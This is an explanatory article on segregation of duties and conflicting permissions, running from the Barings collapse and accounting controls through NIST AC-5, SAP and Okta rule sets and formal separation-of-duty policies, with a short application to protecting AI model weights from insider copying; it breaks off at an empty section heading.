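# Segregation of duties and conflicting permissions, from financial controls to AI model weights

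## What segregation of duties is and how it arose

Segregation of duties, also called separation of duties, means dividing a task among people so that no one can complete and conceal a harmful act alone. Accountants developed the idea to protect money. For example, the clerk who writes the cheques does not also check the bank statement. Computer security specialists adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s as records moved onto computers, and organisations now apply it largely by controlling what their staff can do in software. The same reasoning applies to other things worth stealing, including the files that hold a trained AI model.

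### The collapse of Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, failed on 26 February 1995 because of one trader in Singapore. Nick Leeson had joined its subsidiary there in 1992 as general manager and head trader. The bank authorised him to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Its managers considered this low-risk because it left no open bets on the market. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he spent two and a half years making such bets on Japanese share and bond prices. He also sold options that exposed the bank to unlimited loss.

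The back office, the staff who process the paperwork for each trade, normally discovers a trader's losses. Leeson also ran the back office in Singapore, so he could alter the number and details of the trades that London saw and hide the losses in secret accounts. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the British Parliament that the hidden loss was more than £20 million by the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 meanwhile showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

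Clarke was presenting the findings of the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). People inside the bank had known about the conflict in Leeson's job. Internal auditors reviewed the Singapore company in August 1994 and recommended that he give up the back office, but management did not act. The company's outside auditor judged its controls for that year satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of separation. At the end of 1994 the group still had recorded capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if the losses had been discovered then.

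It is harder to say how much separation alone would have achieved, because several controls failed together. The London office sent the Singapore office money to cover the losses without any independent check on the requests. Managers in London apparently believed that they were lending clients more than £300 million, against collateral of about £31 million, and did not ask why. They also did not question the remarkable profits of a supposedly riskless business. An independent back office would have produced true figures, but these would have helped only if somebody in London had read them. The inquiry nonetheless listed clear segregation of duties among its five lessons for management and called it fundamental to any effective control system.

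### Four duties around one payment

The work involved in handling any asset falls into four duties. Authorising is deciding that a transaction may go ahead. Custody is holding the asset, or being able to move it. Recording is writing down what happened, and reconciling is comparing that record with the asset itself or with an outsider's account of it.

Audit offices differ on which duties they list separately. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists authorisation, custody and recording. Kansas State University's *Components of the Internal Control Activity* lists the same three and allows nobody to hold more than one. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)* groups reconciling with accounting. Listing reconciliation separately makes it easier to notice when nobody is doing it. Barings, for example, had plenty of records, but nobody in London compared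 the requests for money with any known trading position.

Suppose a company owes a supplier £40,000. A manager approves the invoice. A cashier, who controls the bank account, pays approved invoices to the bank details on file. A bookkeeper maintains the ledger and the supplier file. At the end of the month, a reconciler compares the ledger with the bank statement and with the supplier's statement of what the company has paid. Any of them who tries to steal the money alone faces a check by one of the others. If the cashier sends the money to himself, for instance, the bank statement shows a payment that the ledger does not. That check is lost if one person holds any two of the duties.

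| Duties in the same hands | What that person can do |
|---|---|
| Authorising and custody | Approve an invoice from an invented supplier and send the money to a private account. The bookkeeper receives a properly approved payment to enter. |
| Authorising and recording | Add an invented supplier to the file, with private bank details, and approve its invoice. The cashier pays in good faith. |
| Authorising and reconciling | Approve the same invoice twice, by mistake or as a favour to the supplier, and pass over the surplus on the supplier's statement. |
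| Custody and recording | Send £40,000 to a private account and enter it as a routine expense, so that ledger and bank statement agree. |
| Custody and reconciling | Send £40,000 to a private account, enter nothing, and certify that ledger and bank statement agree. |
| Recording and reconciling | Replace the supplier's bank details with private ones, let the cashier pay, and ignore the supplier's statement that the invoice is still open. |

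Leeson both made the trades and kept the records of them, the combination in the second row of the table. The people who supplied the cash did no reconciliation.

Two colleagues who agree to steal together can defeat segregation of duties by combining the abilities it divided between them. The University of Northern Iowa aims to ensure that no employee "or group of employees" can both commit a fraud and conceal it in the normal course of their work, which no division of duties can achieve against a large enough group. Segregation does force a thief to find an accomplice, which is risky because the colleague approached may report it. UCLA accordingly lists discouraging collusion among the benefits.

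Separation also requires more staff. A department of two cannot fill four posts. UCLA requires a detailed supervisory review instead when a department is too small to divide the work. A substitute safeguard like this is called a compensating control.

### From the ledger to the computer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, set out eight principles for designing mechanisms that control who may use stored data. One was "separation of privilege", which they traced to a remark by the computer scientist Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only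 when two people give the correct command.

Separation of privilege is narrower than the accountants' idea. It governs a single act, since both keys open the same lock, whereas the four duties are different acts spread over days or weeks. It also does not specify what either key-holder may do elsewhere in the system.

The accounting version reached computer security in 1987 through *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military rules were mainly meant to keep secrets from people without clearance. Businesses care at least as much about whether their data are correct, and a clerk who is allowed to see the accounts may still falsify them.

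Their remedy was to stop people from touching important data directly. In the Clark–Wilson model, a user may change a protected item, such as a ledger, only by running an approved procedure that takes the data from one valid state to another. The system stores each right as a triple:

(user, procedure, set of data items)

The triple (bookkeeper, post a payment, {supplier ledger}) lets the bookkeeper post payments to the ledger but not edit its figures directly. Every procedure must also log enough for somebody to reconstruct what it did, and a separate procedure checks whether the data are still valid.

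The scheme separates duties in two ways. First, the list of triples must respect the division of duties, so that nobody is authorised to run the procedures for both recording and reconciling. Second, the person who certifies that a procedure is sound may not run it. Otherwise, a programmer could certify a payment procedure containing a hidden transfer to his own account, then run it and leave a log full of approved operations. The computer enforces only four of the model's nine rules. The other five require people to certify that the procedures are correct and the division of duties is sensible, so the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgement.

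The paper soon prompted a three-day meeting in Massachusetts, sponsored in October 1987 by groups from two computing societies and two US government bodies, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then the National Bureau of Standards. Public auditors have since written the idea into their own rules. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers building and running computer systems as well as handling money. It suggests separating the design, testing and installation of a new system from one another, or separating transaction processing from database management, so that no one person controls every critical stage.

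### Permissions, roles and toxic combinations

In a computer system, the four duties become permissions. A permission is a right to perform one action on one resource, such as reading a storage bucket or approving an invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished permission to read a file from permission to write to it. They also pointed out that, besides asking whether someone can open a file today, one must ask whether that person can change the list of people who may open it, whether they can change who controls that list, and so on.

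Most organisations bundle permissions into roles, which are named sets of permissions that people receive as a unit, usually because of their job. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use, recommends roles because administrators then don't have to deal with every user separately. It also warns that a role can give its members more permissions than their work requires. A role can also combine two permissions that nobody would knowingly have given to the same person.

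A toxic combination is a set of two or more permissions that are acceptable separately but dangerous when one person holds them all. Each row of the payment table describes one. Some rules forbid anyone to hold such a set (static separation), while others forbid only using the permissions together on the same item or in the same session (dynamic separation).

People often confuse segregation of duties with least privilege, the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions that the job requires. Segregation of duties limits which duties and permissions one person can combine. A badly designed job can satisfy least privilege and still contain a conflict. Barings had made Leeson responsible for both trading and the back office, so he needed the permissions for both, and removing his unnecessary permissions would not have removed the conflict.

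Two-person approval, which descends from the two-key lock, is a technical rule that an action runs only after a second authorised person agrees. It governs only how many people an action needs, so a company can require two signatures on every payment and still let one of the signatories reconcile the account. The second signature makes a false payment harder to send, but one of the two people best placed to send it is also responsible for finding it.

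These distinctions also apply to assets other than money. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A person who can read the weight files has something close to custody, because he can take a copy as a cashier can take cash. The theft is harder to notice, though, because the original stays in place and the access log may be the only record of the copying.

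### The control in NIST's catalogue

Separation of duties has its own entry, AC-5, in NIST's catalogue. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access rights in its systems to support that separation. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, a reference page that reproduces the control, places it in the catalogue's moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of safeguards for systems where a failure would do more than minor harm. NIST released a revised catalogue in August 2025 but did not change AC-5.

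NIST explains in the accompanying discussion that segregation of duties addresses the abuse of privileges a person legitimately has. It aims to reduce the risk of malicious acts "without collusion", the same modest aim that segregation of duties can support in accounting. NIST advises dividing business functions and support functions among different people or roles, and having different people carry out different system support tasks.

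The staff who administer access should not also administer audit. An access administrator can grant himself any permission, use it and withdraw it an hour later, leaving the log as the only evidence. If he also runs the logging system, he can delete that evidence. In accounting terms, he would control authorisation and record-keeping, and could give himself custody whenever he liked.

NIST also notes that conflicts can span systems and applications, and tells organisations to consider all their systems when they write the policy. Someone who can approve invoices in the purchasing software and release payments through the bank's website holds a toxic combination, but a review of either system alone would find only a single harmless permission. The same is true of an engineer who can read model weights in one cloud account and delete access logs in another.

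AC-5 leaves a blank for the duties that need separating, and each organisation fills it in. A bank and an AI developer could both comply even if their lists had no entry in common, and an organisation that listed only one trivial conflict could also claim to have met the wording.

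## Writing the list of conflicting permissions

An organisation fills the blank in AC-5 with a rule set, a list of its toxic combinations that gives each one's potential harm, severity and owner. Few people have both kinds of knowledge needed to write one. An accountant knows that nobody should be able to both invent a supplier and pay it, but probably not which of several thousand permissions would allow this. The administrator of the accounting software knows the permissions but may never have thought about the fraud.

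### From a harm to a permission

Writing the list starts with describing a harm that one person could cause. *Building a Rule Set*, a training page from the German business software company SAP, gives the example of an employee who raises his own salary in the personnel records and then runs the payroll, which pays him the new amount. The next step is to identify the duties the harm requires, which here are changing pay data and processing payroll. The last step is to find what allows a user to perform each duty in the software. SAP gives every program that a user can start a short code. PA30 opens the salary record, and PA03 and PAUX belong to payroll processing.

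Most harms can be done in several ways. The employee could also change his benefits or enter false working hours before the payroll runs, so payroll processing conflicts with those duties too.

*A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (Ferroni, 2022) gives a method for analysing a process for the first time. The analyst lists the people and departments involved and what each does, then labels every activity as authorisation, recording, custody or verification (Ferroni's term for reconciling). If one department performs the same type of duty on the same asset twice, a single line is enough. For instance, drafting a purchasing plan and submitting it to the board both count as recording, so they can share a line. The analyst then compares every pair of lines to find people who have different duties over the same asset.

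A large organisation has too many permissions for people to check every pair for conflicts. *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello, 2008) describes a company with 90,287 users and 12,314 permissions across 67 applications. Those permissions form about 76 million pairs. Business staff instead divided the company's work into a tree of 298 activities and marked 437 pairs of activities as conflicting. Application owners then recorded which permissions supported each activity. This produced 42,515 links, but no owner had to deal with more than about a thousand. From these two lists, the researchers could deduce about 4 million conflicting pairs of roles without anyone having to list them by hand.

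Their paper also explains why a rule should refer to permissions and not only to the names of roles. Suppose a rule forbids anyone to be both a "supplier clerk" and a "payment clerk", and an administrator later creates a "treasury assistant" role with the same payment permissions. Someone can now be a supplier clerk and a treasury assistant without breaking the rule, and can commit the fraud it was meant to prevent. A rule that refers to the permissions themselves would cover the new role without being changed.

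### A matrix for purchasing and payment

Paying a supplier can be split into five duties: creating the supplier's record, entering the invoice, approving the payment, releasing the money and reconciling the bank account. Creating the record here includes changing the supplier's bank details, which is often more useful to a thief than adding a new supplier. Ferroni (2016) points out in *Implementing Segregation of Duties* that a conflict matrix is symmetrical, because if custody conflicts with authorisation then authorisation conflicts with custody. No duty conflicts with itself, so five duties make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the rest of the grid can stay empty.

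| | Enter invoice | Approve payment | Release payment | Reconcile bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create supplier | Invent a supplier and enter an invoice from it, which colleagues pay as routine. | Invent a supplier and approve payments to it. | Put private bank details on a real supplier's record and send the next payment there. | Put private bank details on a supplier's record, let a colleague pay, and ignore the unfamiliar account on the bank statement. |
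| Enter invoice | | Enter a false invoice and approve it. | Enter a false invoice and pay it. | Enter false invoices to explain payments that the company did not owe. |
| Approve payment | | | Approve a payment that nobody is owed and send it. | Approve the same invoice twice for a friendly supplier and ignore the duplicate on the bank statement. |
| Release payment | | | | Send money to a private account and certify that the bank statement is in order. |

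The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) tested the Texas city's accounting and personnel software for 49 conflicting pairs, based on guidance from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The 49 include close counterparts of eight of the ten pairs above. The two missing pairs join bank reconciliation to creating suppliers and to approving purchases. The frauds they allow both exploit a genuine invoice, and the supplier may well notice that its money has not arrived or has arrived twice, so an organisation could reasonably rate these pairs low. Recording that judgement is better than leaving the pairs out without explanation.

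The matrix is also too strict for some workplaces. Ferroni (2016) describes two employees who both record and authorise transactions, but each authorises only what the other has recorded. They hold conflicting permissions but still check each other on every transaction. A dynamic rule would allow this arrangement, while a static one would forbid it.

Other conflicts are "purely formal". A clerk who compares an invoice with the order before passing it to a manager is technically both recording and verifying, but nobody would want the clerk to stop. Ferroni tried two ways of handling these conflicts. Keeping every activity in the matrix and labelling the harmless conflicts produced huge tables. Grouping minor activities beforehand worked better because the people who ran each process could review the smaller matrix, although a few formal conflicts remained.

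### How software stores a rule

SAP Access Control, SAP's product for finding conflicting permissions, stores each rule in layers. The two program codes in this example come from *Rulesets in SAP Access Control*, a guide to the product published by SAP PRESS.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm | Invent a supplier and enter an invoice from it |
| Function | A duty needed for the harm | Maintain supplier records; enter supplier invoices |
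| Action | A program that performs the duty | FK02 changes a supplier's record; FB60 posts a supplier's invoice |
| Authorisation value | What the user may do in that program, and where | Change records, and not only display them, for company 1000 |

SAP calls the bottom layer a "permission", but a permission as used here requires both lower layers. Someone who can start SU01, the program for managing user accounts, may only be able to view them. SAP PRESS therefore explains that the rule should count SU01 as dangerous only when the user also has activity value 01 (create), 02 (change), 05 (lock) or 06 (delete).

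A person has a duty if he can use any one of the actions in the function for that duty, with its authorisation values. He has the toxic combination if he has the duty for every function in the risk.

Some permissions are dangerous on their own. One of SAP's payroll examples is printing salary statements on a printer that unauthorised people can reach. The product has separate categories for such risks, "critical action" and "critical permission". Colantonio and colleagues found 2,566 permissions that each allowed conflicting activities. This happens when, for example, an application uses the same function to create and approve an invoice. Moving permissions between people cannot separate those duties, so the organisation has to change the application or add a compensating control.

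### From one rule to 108 pairs

Suppose staff can maintain supplier records through 12 actions and enter invoices through 9. The single business rule that nobody may do both then expands to 12 × 9 = 108 pairs of actions, any of which would be enough for the fraud. If each action also has two authorisation values, either of which makes it usable, there are 24 × 18 = 432 combinations.

With these layers, nobody has to write the pairs by hand. An administrator maintains 12 + 9 = 21 entries, and the software combines them into 12 × 9 = 108 pairs. If the company introduces another way of changing a supplier's record, one new entry adds nine pairs. Forgetting one of the 12 actions likewise leaves out nine pairs. SAP PRESS warns that administrators must rerun the program that generates the pairs whenever they edit a rule. Until they do, the scan won't reflect the edit.

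Harms that need three duties expand much faster. In general, if a risk has *k* functions with *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ actions and applies to *s* separate systems, the number of technical rules is

*s* × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

SAP's *Rule Generation*, a manual page for an earlier version of the product, gives the example of a risk with three functions of 21, 46 and 34 actions on three systems. That makes 98,532 rules (21 × 46 × 34 × 3), more than twice the product's limit of 46,656 per risk. The limit probably comes from the format of the rule identifiers. A community post by alessandr0, an SAP specialist, shows that each identifier reserves three characters for the combination of actions, and the 26 letters and 10 digits allow 36³ = 46,656 three-character codes.

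Breaking a three-duty risk into pairs of duties would avoid the limit, but the pairs might forbid harmless combinations. In College Station's software, for example, a person who can generate the electronic payment file can include only approved invoices and approved bank details. The auditors considered the risk far greater if the same person could also maintain supplier records and approve both invoices and changes.

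### Two lists that must not meet

Other current products have a simpler format. In Okta's software for managing staff accounts, the administrator enters two lists of permissions, and a person breaks the rule by holding at least one permission from each.

The lists can be any length. One of Okta's examples has a single permission on each list, creating a purchase order on one and approving a purchase order on the other. A longer rule puts "Administer User Accounts" on List 1 and three permissions on List 2: modifying financial data, approving system changes and seeing sensitive customer information. With 12 permissions on one list and 9 on the other, a single rule would cover the same 108 pairs as before. The product can block a request that would create the conflict, or allow it after a specified series of approvals.

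Long lists are convenient but can forbid pairs that nobody intended to forbid. One of Okta's examples has "Process Payments" and "Generate Financial Reports" on List 1, with "Approve Payment Batches" and "Modify Vendor Information" on List 2. Processing payments clearly conflicts with approving them. The harm in generating reports and modifying vendor information is much less clear, but the rule forbids that pair too. Whoever writes a rule should be able to name the harm for every pair it covers, and should split the rule if some pairs have none.

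A rule in this format can also be unable to detect any conflict. Some applications store a user's access in a field that can hold only one value at a time, and Okta notes that a rule comparing two values of such a field will never report a conflict. This does no harm, because the application already prevents the combination, but the lack of reported conflicts is not evidence that the other rules work.

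### What makes a rule wrong

Badly written rules flag people who cannot do the harm (false positives) and miss people who can (false negatives). False positives waste time, but someone can investigate them because they appear in a report. A false negative may be discovered only after a theft.

Many false positives come from rules that leave out the bottom layer. A rule that lists FK02 without requiring the right to change records will report everyone who is allowed to view a supplier's address. College Station had a similar problem. Its scan found 52 people who could apparently both maintain time data and process payroll, 25 of them outside the finance, IT and human resources departments. One source was the role the city gives to timekeepers, who enter working hours. The payroll staff replied that timekeepers could open the time-entry screen but almost none of the payroll menus. They offered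 to test whether timekeepers could manage without the payroll permission. The test would be worth doing because a later change to the menus could turn the false positive into a real conflict.

Rules can also ignore where a permission applies. In an example from SAP PRESS, an employee posts supplier invoices for company 1000 and changes supplier records for company 2000, both subsidiaries of the same group. A rule that checks only the two programs will report him, even though he cannot do both things for either company. SAP's product can also compare the company codes, but SAP PRESS recommends this only for selected risks because it slows the analysis.

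This correction can also introduce errors. If both subsidiaries use the same bank details for a shared supplier, an employee who changes them for company 2000 also redirects company 1000's payments. Colantonio and colleagues warn more generally that work on one object can affect others, so rights over different data may still conflict. They usually treated all the data in one application as a single domain, which is cruder than separating individual records but less likely to miss a connection.

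The conflicts NIST warns about between permissions in different systems need their own rules. *Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022) describes a development bank that used SAP for finance and purchasing but other software for treasury, loans and international transfers. SAP's ready-made rules covered only the SAP systems, so the project team listed every permission in the other systems, grouped the permissions into functions such as creating a supplier or processing a payment, and worked out which functions conflicted. The team also had to correct the data before the rules could work, because some people had different user names in different systems. The whole project, including the transfer of user data between systems, took about ten months.

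Ready-made lists are a useful start. SAP calls its list a template and expects customers to add the risks and functions specific to their business. The list can also contain errors, which a company will adopt if it doesn't review the list first. According to SAP's support article *ARA*, the standard rule for the payment program FBZ0 included the value for displaying a payment proposal as well as the value for editing one. In the forum discussion *F-02 and FB01 Permission Level Definitions in SAP GRC Ruleset*, a customer complained that the standard rules reported staff who could process only customer invoices as able to process supplier invoices. This happened because the rules tested for an authorisation that both jobs require.

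A default list cannot include programs that the company has written for itself, and it goes out of date as the company buys new systems. ISACA's *Five Easy Technical Tips for an Optimized SAP GRC ARA Report* describes several faults that arise during maintenance:

- One table lists a program as active and another does not, so the rule is incomplete.
- The author joins authorisation values with AND where OR is correct. The rule then reports only people who can create, change and delete supplier records, and misses someone who can only change them.
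- Several functions cover the same duty, and an administrator who adds a new program updates only some of them.

The list may also have no rule for a particular harm. College Station's 49 pairs did not include changing a supplier's record and approving that change, but the auditors found the problem by examining how approvals worked. Two finance managers could edit suppliers' bank details and were also the approvers for such edits, and the software let them approve their own. An earlier audit had found more than 5,132 self-approved additions and changes to supplier records between 2015 and 2022. There had been none since, although self-approval was still possible.

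Mastering SAP's *When to Use Organization Rules and Reporting in Compliance Calibrator*, an article about an earlier SAP tool, warns that a first scan may produce thousands or even millions of conflicts. It says that most companies conclude on review that the majority are real, although they often suspect false positives at first. The article gives no figures for this, but the claim is still a reason to test a rule before weakening it. An administrator can create one test account that should break the rule and another that lacks one of the authorisations needed to break it, then check that the software reports only the first.

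Relying on one list is risky for similar reasons. According to SAP's *Reasonable Assurance Report (ISAE 3000)*, an outside auditor examining the roles supplied with one of SAP's cloud products combined SAP's rule set with ISACA's guidance and the auditor's own definitions to get wider coverage.

### Severity and ownership

Each entry needs a severity rating so that the organisation knows which conflicts to deal with first. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* tells auditors to judge both how likely a problem is and how much damage it would do. The manual applies this method to whole areas of an audit, but it works equally well for individual rules. In the purchasing matrix, the combination of releasing payments and reconciling the bank account deserves the highest rating, because one person could take money and hide the theft. Combining invoice entry with reconciliation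 is less serious, because someone with both permissions could disguise a bad payment but not send one.

GAO's auditors assess the underlying risk before they consider compensating controls, and must document whether those controls are effective. Rule writers would do well to rate the underlying risk first too. If they rate a conflict "low" because a manager reviews the payments every month, the rating may stay low after the reviews stop because nobody thinks to raise it.

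Risk ratings help set priorities only if they differ from pair to pair. College Station's audit describes all 49 of its pairs as high risk. Ten of them involve the right to rearrange the hierarchies used in financial reports, and one of those ten combines it with the right to maintain customer records. That combination could distort a report, but it is hard to see why it should have the same priority as one that lets someone invent a supplier and pay it.

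The manager responsible for a process should own the rules that protect it. For example, the head of purchasing should own a rule about suppliers. This person can judge whether the harm is realistic and whether the work could be divided differently. SAP assigns business process owners to identify risks, security administrators to translate them into technical terms, and senior officers to help settle questions that affect several departments. A rule about creating suppliers and releasing payments may concern both purchasing and treasury, but it still needs one named owner, or each department may leave it to the other.

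A manager who owns a rule that restricts him has a conflict, because he could weaken it. Under a test that Ferroni quotes, nobody should influence the design of a control, its implementation and the reporting of how well it works. SAP's product can require approval for changes to a risk or function, and it keeps a history of those changes. An organisation that maintains its rules in a spreadsheet needs an equivalent, such as having internal audit approve any deletion of a rule or reduction in its severity.

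### Extending the matrix to IT work

Ferroni applies the same method to software development. Developers write the code, which he classifies as a recording duty. A change advisory board decides which changes may go ahead, which is authorisation, and IT operations staff look after the live system, which is custody. Different people should therefore hold each of these duties.

| Duties in the same hands | Harm |
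|---|---|
| Write code and deploy it | Add a hidden transfer to the payment program and put it into use before anyone else has read it. |
| Write code and approve changes | Approve one's own malicious change, which the operations staff install in good faith. |
| Grant access and use a sensitive system | Give oneself permission to alter financial data, then alter it. |
| Grant access and review logs | Give a private account access to confidential files and report that the logs show nothing unusual. |
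| Copy a sensitive file and export files | Copy the file to an ordinary folder and send it outside the organisation. |
| Export files and review transfer logs | Send out a file that a colleague has left in an ordinary folder and record the transfer as legitimate. |

The permissions behind these duties can be harder to find than those in accounting software. "Deploy code" obviously includes installing a program on the live system, but it should also include editing the script that installs programs automatically, since a developer who controls that script can deploy anything. "Grant access" also includes resetting a colleague's password or adding someone to a group that already has the permission.

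Copying a sensitive file differs from paying a supplier because many people may need to read the file for their work. The rule cannot keep them all away from the file, but it can stop them from also being able to send it out. The same approach suits model weights. Suppose there are four ways to copy the weights (reading the file directly, copying the disk, restoring a backup and using an administrator's account) and five ways to send data outside. The rule then expands to 20 pairs. An author who forgets about backups will leave out five of them, and the report will not show who can restore a backup and send data out.

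## Stating separation rules formally and checking them

Separation rules limit which permissions one person may hold, and are meant to make a harmful task require several people. But the rules may still leave one employee able to do the whole task, even if nobody breaks them. If the organisation states both the rules and their purpose exactly, a computer can search for such gaps.

### The policy and the mechanism

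Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, computer scientists at Purdue University, distinguished the purpose from the restrictions in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007). They call the purpose a policy. A policy lists the *n* permissions that a sensitive task requires and sets a number *k*, with 1 < *k* ≤ *n*. The policy holds if no group of fewer than *k* people has all *n* permissions between them. They write it as

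ssod⟨{p1, …, pn}, *k*⟩

With *k* = 2, nobody can do the task alone. With *k* = 3, no two colleagues can do it together either, so a thief would need two accomplices.

Most access-control software offers a different kind of rule. The administrator lists *m* roles and a number *t*, with 1 < *t* ≤ *m*, and the software forbids any user to hold *t* or more of the listed roles:

smer⟨{r1, …, rm}, *t*⟩

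Usually *m* and *t* are both 2, which means that two roles exclude each other. A constraint like this limits how many of these roles each user can hold, while the policy limits the permissions that a group of users can hold together. Whether the constraint enforces the policy therefore depends on which permissions each role contains. If a single role contains all *n* permissions, no constraint of this kind can enforce the policy.

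A separation policy and the role constraint meant to enforce it are easy to confuse, partly because the American standard for role-based access control calls the constraint "static separation of duty". Li and colleagues warn that administrators may then write constraints without stating what they should achieve. Constraints that once enforced the policy can also stop doing so when somebody adds a permission to a role.

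Even specialists can misstate the policy. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) represents it as a requirement that at least *k* users have access to something on the list. This is weaker than the policy. If one person holds all three permissions for a task and two colleagues hold one each, the requirement is met for *k* = 3, even though the first person can complete the task alone.

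### A worked example with three roles

Suppose a fraud requires three permissions: creating a supplier (p1), entering an invoice (p2) and approving the payment (p3). The company has three roles.

| Role | Create supplier (p1) | Enter invoice (p2) | Approve payment (p3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| R3 | No | No | Yes |

The company wants the task to need at least two people, so its policy is ssod⟨{p1, p2, p3}, 2⟩. An administrator notices that R1 and R2 together contain all three permissions and makes them mutually exclusive. Later Mary receives R1 and R3. R1 gives her p1 and p2, and R3 gives her p3, so she can invent a supplier, enter its invoice and approve the payment. The software reports no violation because nobody holds both R1 and R2.

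To close the gap, the administrator has to find every minimal set of roles that together contain all three permissions. Only R1 contains p1, so R1 belongs to every such set. R1 lacks only p3, which both R2 and R3 contain. The dangerous sets are {R1, R2} and {R1, R3}, so nobody who holds R1 may also hold R2 or R3. One person may still hold R2 and R3 together, because neither role allows creating a supplier. These two exclusions prevent anyone from doing the task alone and still allow every harmless combination.

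Now suppose the company wants the task to need three people. Mary holds only R1 and Paul holds only R2. Each has a single role, so neither can break a rule about pairs of roles. But together they have p1, p2 and p3, so two people can do the task and the policy fails.

More exclusions would not help, because an exclusion affects only people who hold at least two roles. Li and colleagues proved more generally that, if no role inherits permissions from another, role constraints can enforce a policy only when no *k* − 1 roles together contain all its permissions. Here *k* − 1 is 2, and R1 and R2 together contain all the permissions, so the company has to redesign the roles, for example by creating three roles with one permission each and forbidding anyone to hold two of them.

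Role constraints can also be stricter than the policy. Suppose that a task requires four roles (engineering, warehouse, accounting and finance) and the policy requires at least three people to complete it. Forbidding anyone to hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles enforces this. But it also forbids Alice to hold both warehouse and accounting when only Bob has engineering and only Carl has finance, even though the task would still need all three of them. Whichever role the administrator leaves out of the constraint, it forbids some harmless arrangement. The same paper includes a proof that role constraints cannot match the policy exactly whenever *k* is more than 2 and less than the number of roles the task requires.

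### How hard the checks are

An organisation may want to answer three different questions about its rules, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

| Question | Difficulty in general | When to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold *t* or more of the listed roles? | Easy. The time grows at most in proportion to users × roles × constraints. | Whenever someone receives a role |
| Does the policy hold for the present staff, so that no group of fewer than *k* can do the task? | coNP-complete | Whenever someone receives a role, if the organisation enforces the policy directly |
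| Do the role constraints guarantee the policy, whoever receives the roles? | coNP-complete, even when *k* = 2 and every constraint is a pair of exclusive roles | Whenever the contents of a role change |

Nobody knows an algorithm that solves a coNP-complete problem quickly in every case. Finding one would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. The result for pairs of exclusive roles surprised Li and colleagues, because organisations had relied on such pairs for years without asking whether the pairs enforced the policy.

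These results describe the worst case, and real cases are usually much easier. The paper cites a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. With *k* = 2, a program only has to look at each user's permissions once. With *k* = 3, it would have to examine every pair of users, about 800 million in all, and with *k* = 4, every group of three, about 10.7 trillion.

Even these numbers shrink if the program ignores permissions that the policy doesn't list. A policy about five permissions divides the bank's users into at most 2⁵ = 32 groups, by which of the five they hold. Two people from the same group can do no more together than either can alone, and people with none of the five add nothing to a pair, so the program has to compare at most 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs of groups. The check becomes difficult only when a policy both lists many permissions and requires many people.

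For the third question, Li and colleagues translate the rules into a form that a satisfiability solver can process. This is a program that looks for true-or-false values meeting a list of conditions. In the example with *k* = 2, the solver looks for one imaginary employee who obeys the rules but can do the whole task:

- To have p1, the employee needs R1.
- To have p2, the employee needs R1 or R2.
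- To have p3, the employee needs R2 or R3.
- To obey the original rule, the employee must not hold both R1 and R2.

The solver finds an answer, R1 and R3 without R2, which are the roles Mary holds. If the administrator adds the condition that nobody may hold both R1 and R3, there is no answer. The employee needs R1 for p1, which rules out both R2 and R3, so he cannot get p3. The constraints therefore guarantee the policy for both present and future staff.

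This check covers roles rather than users, and most organisations have far fewer roles than users. It is also needed less often, because people change jobs more often than administrators redefine roles. The researchers had no data from working systems, so they could not compare the methods conclusively.

### Static and dynamic separation

An administrator can check a static rule from a list of roles and their members, but only the running system can check a dynamic one. The NIST paper *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) points out that a static rule can be too rigid for a business. If nobody who initiates payments may ever authorise one, the company may spend more on extra staff than it would have lost to fraud.

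Static rules can also fail when people change jobs. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods. His manager then replaces his permission to place orders with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise the payment for his own order, although he has never held both permissions at once. The company could prevent this by clearing Bob's open orders before he moves, or by keeping a record of who placed each one.

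The standard for role-based access control that the American National Standards Institute adopted in 2004 has a dynamic rule based on sessions. A session lasts from login to logout, and during it the user activates some of their roles. The rule lets one person hold two conflicting roles but not have both active in the same session. A manual from the database company Sybase gives the example of someone who is both a senior auditor and an equipment buyer.

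The session rule does not prevent fraud by that person. He can log in as a buyer, order equipment and log out, then log in as an auditor and approve the purchase. Li and colleagues conclude that the rule does not enforce separation of duty at all, even though the standard calls it "dynamic separation of duty". The standard also describes the rule as support for least privilege, which is a better account of its value. If a malicious program takes over the buyer's session, it cannot immediately use his powers as an auditor.

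### Rules about a single item

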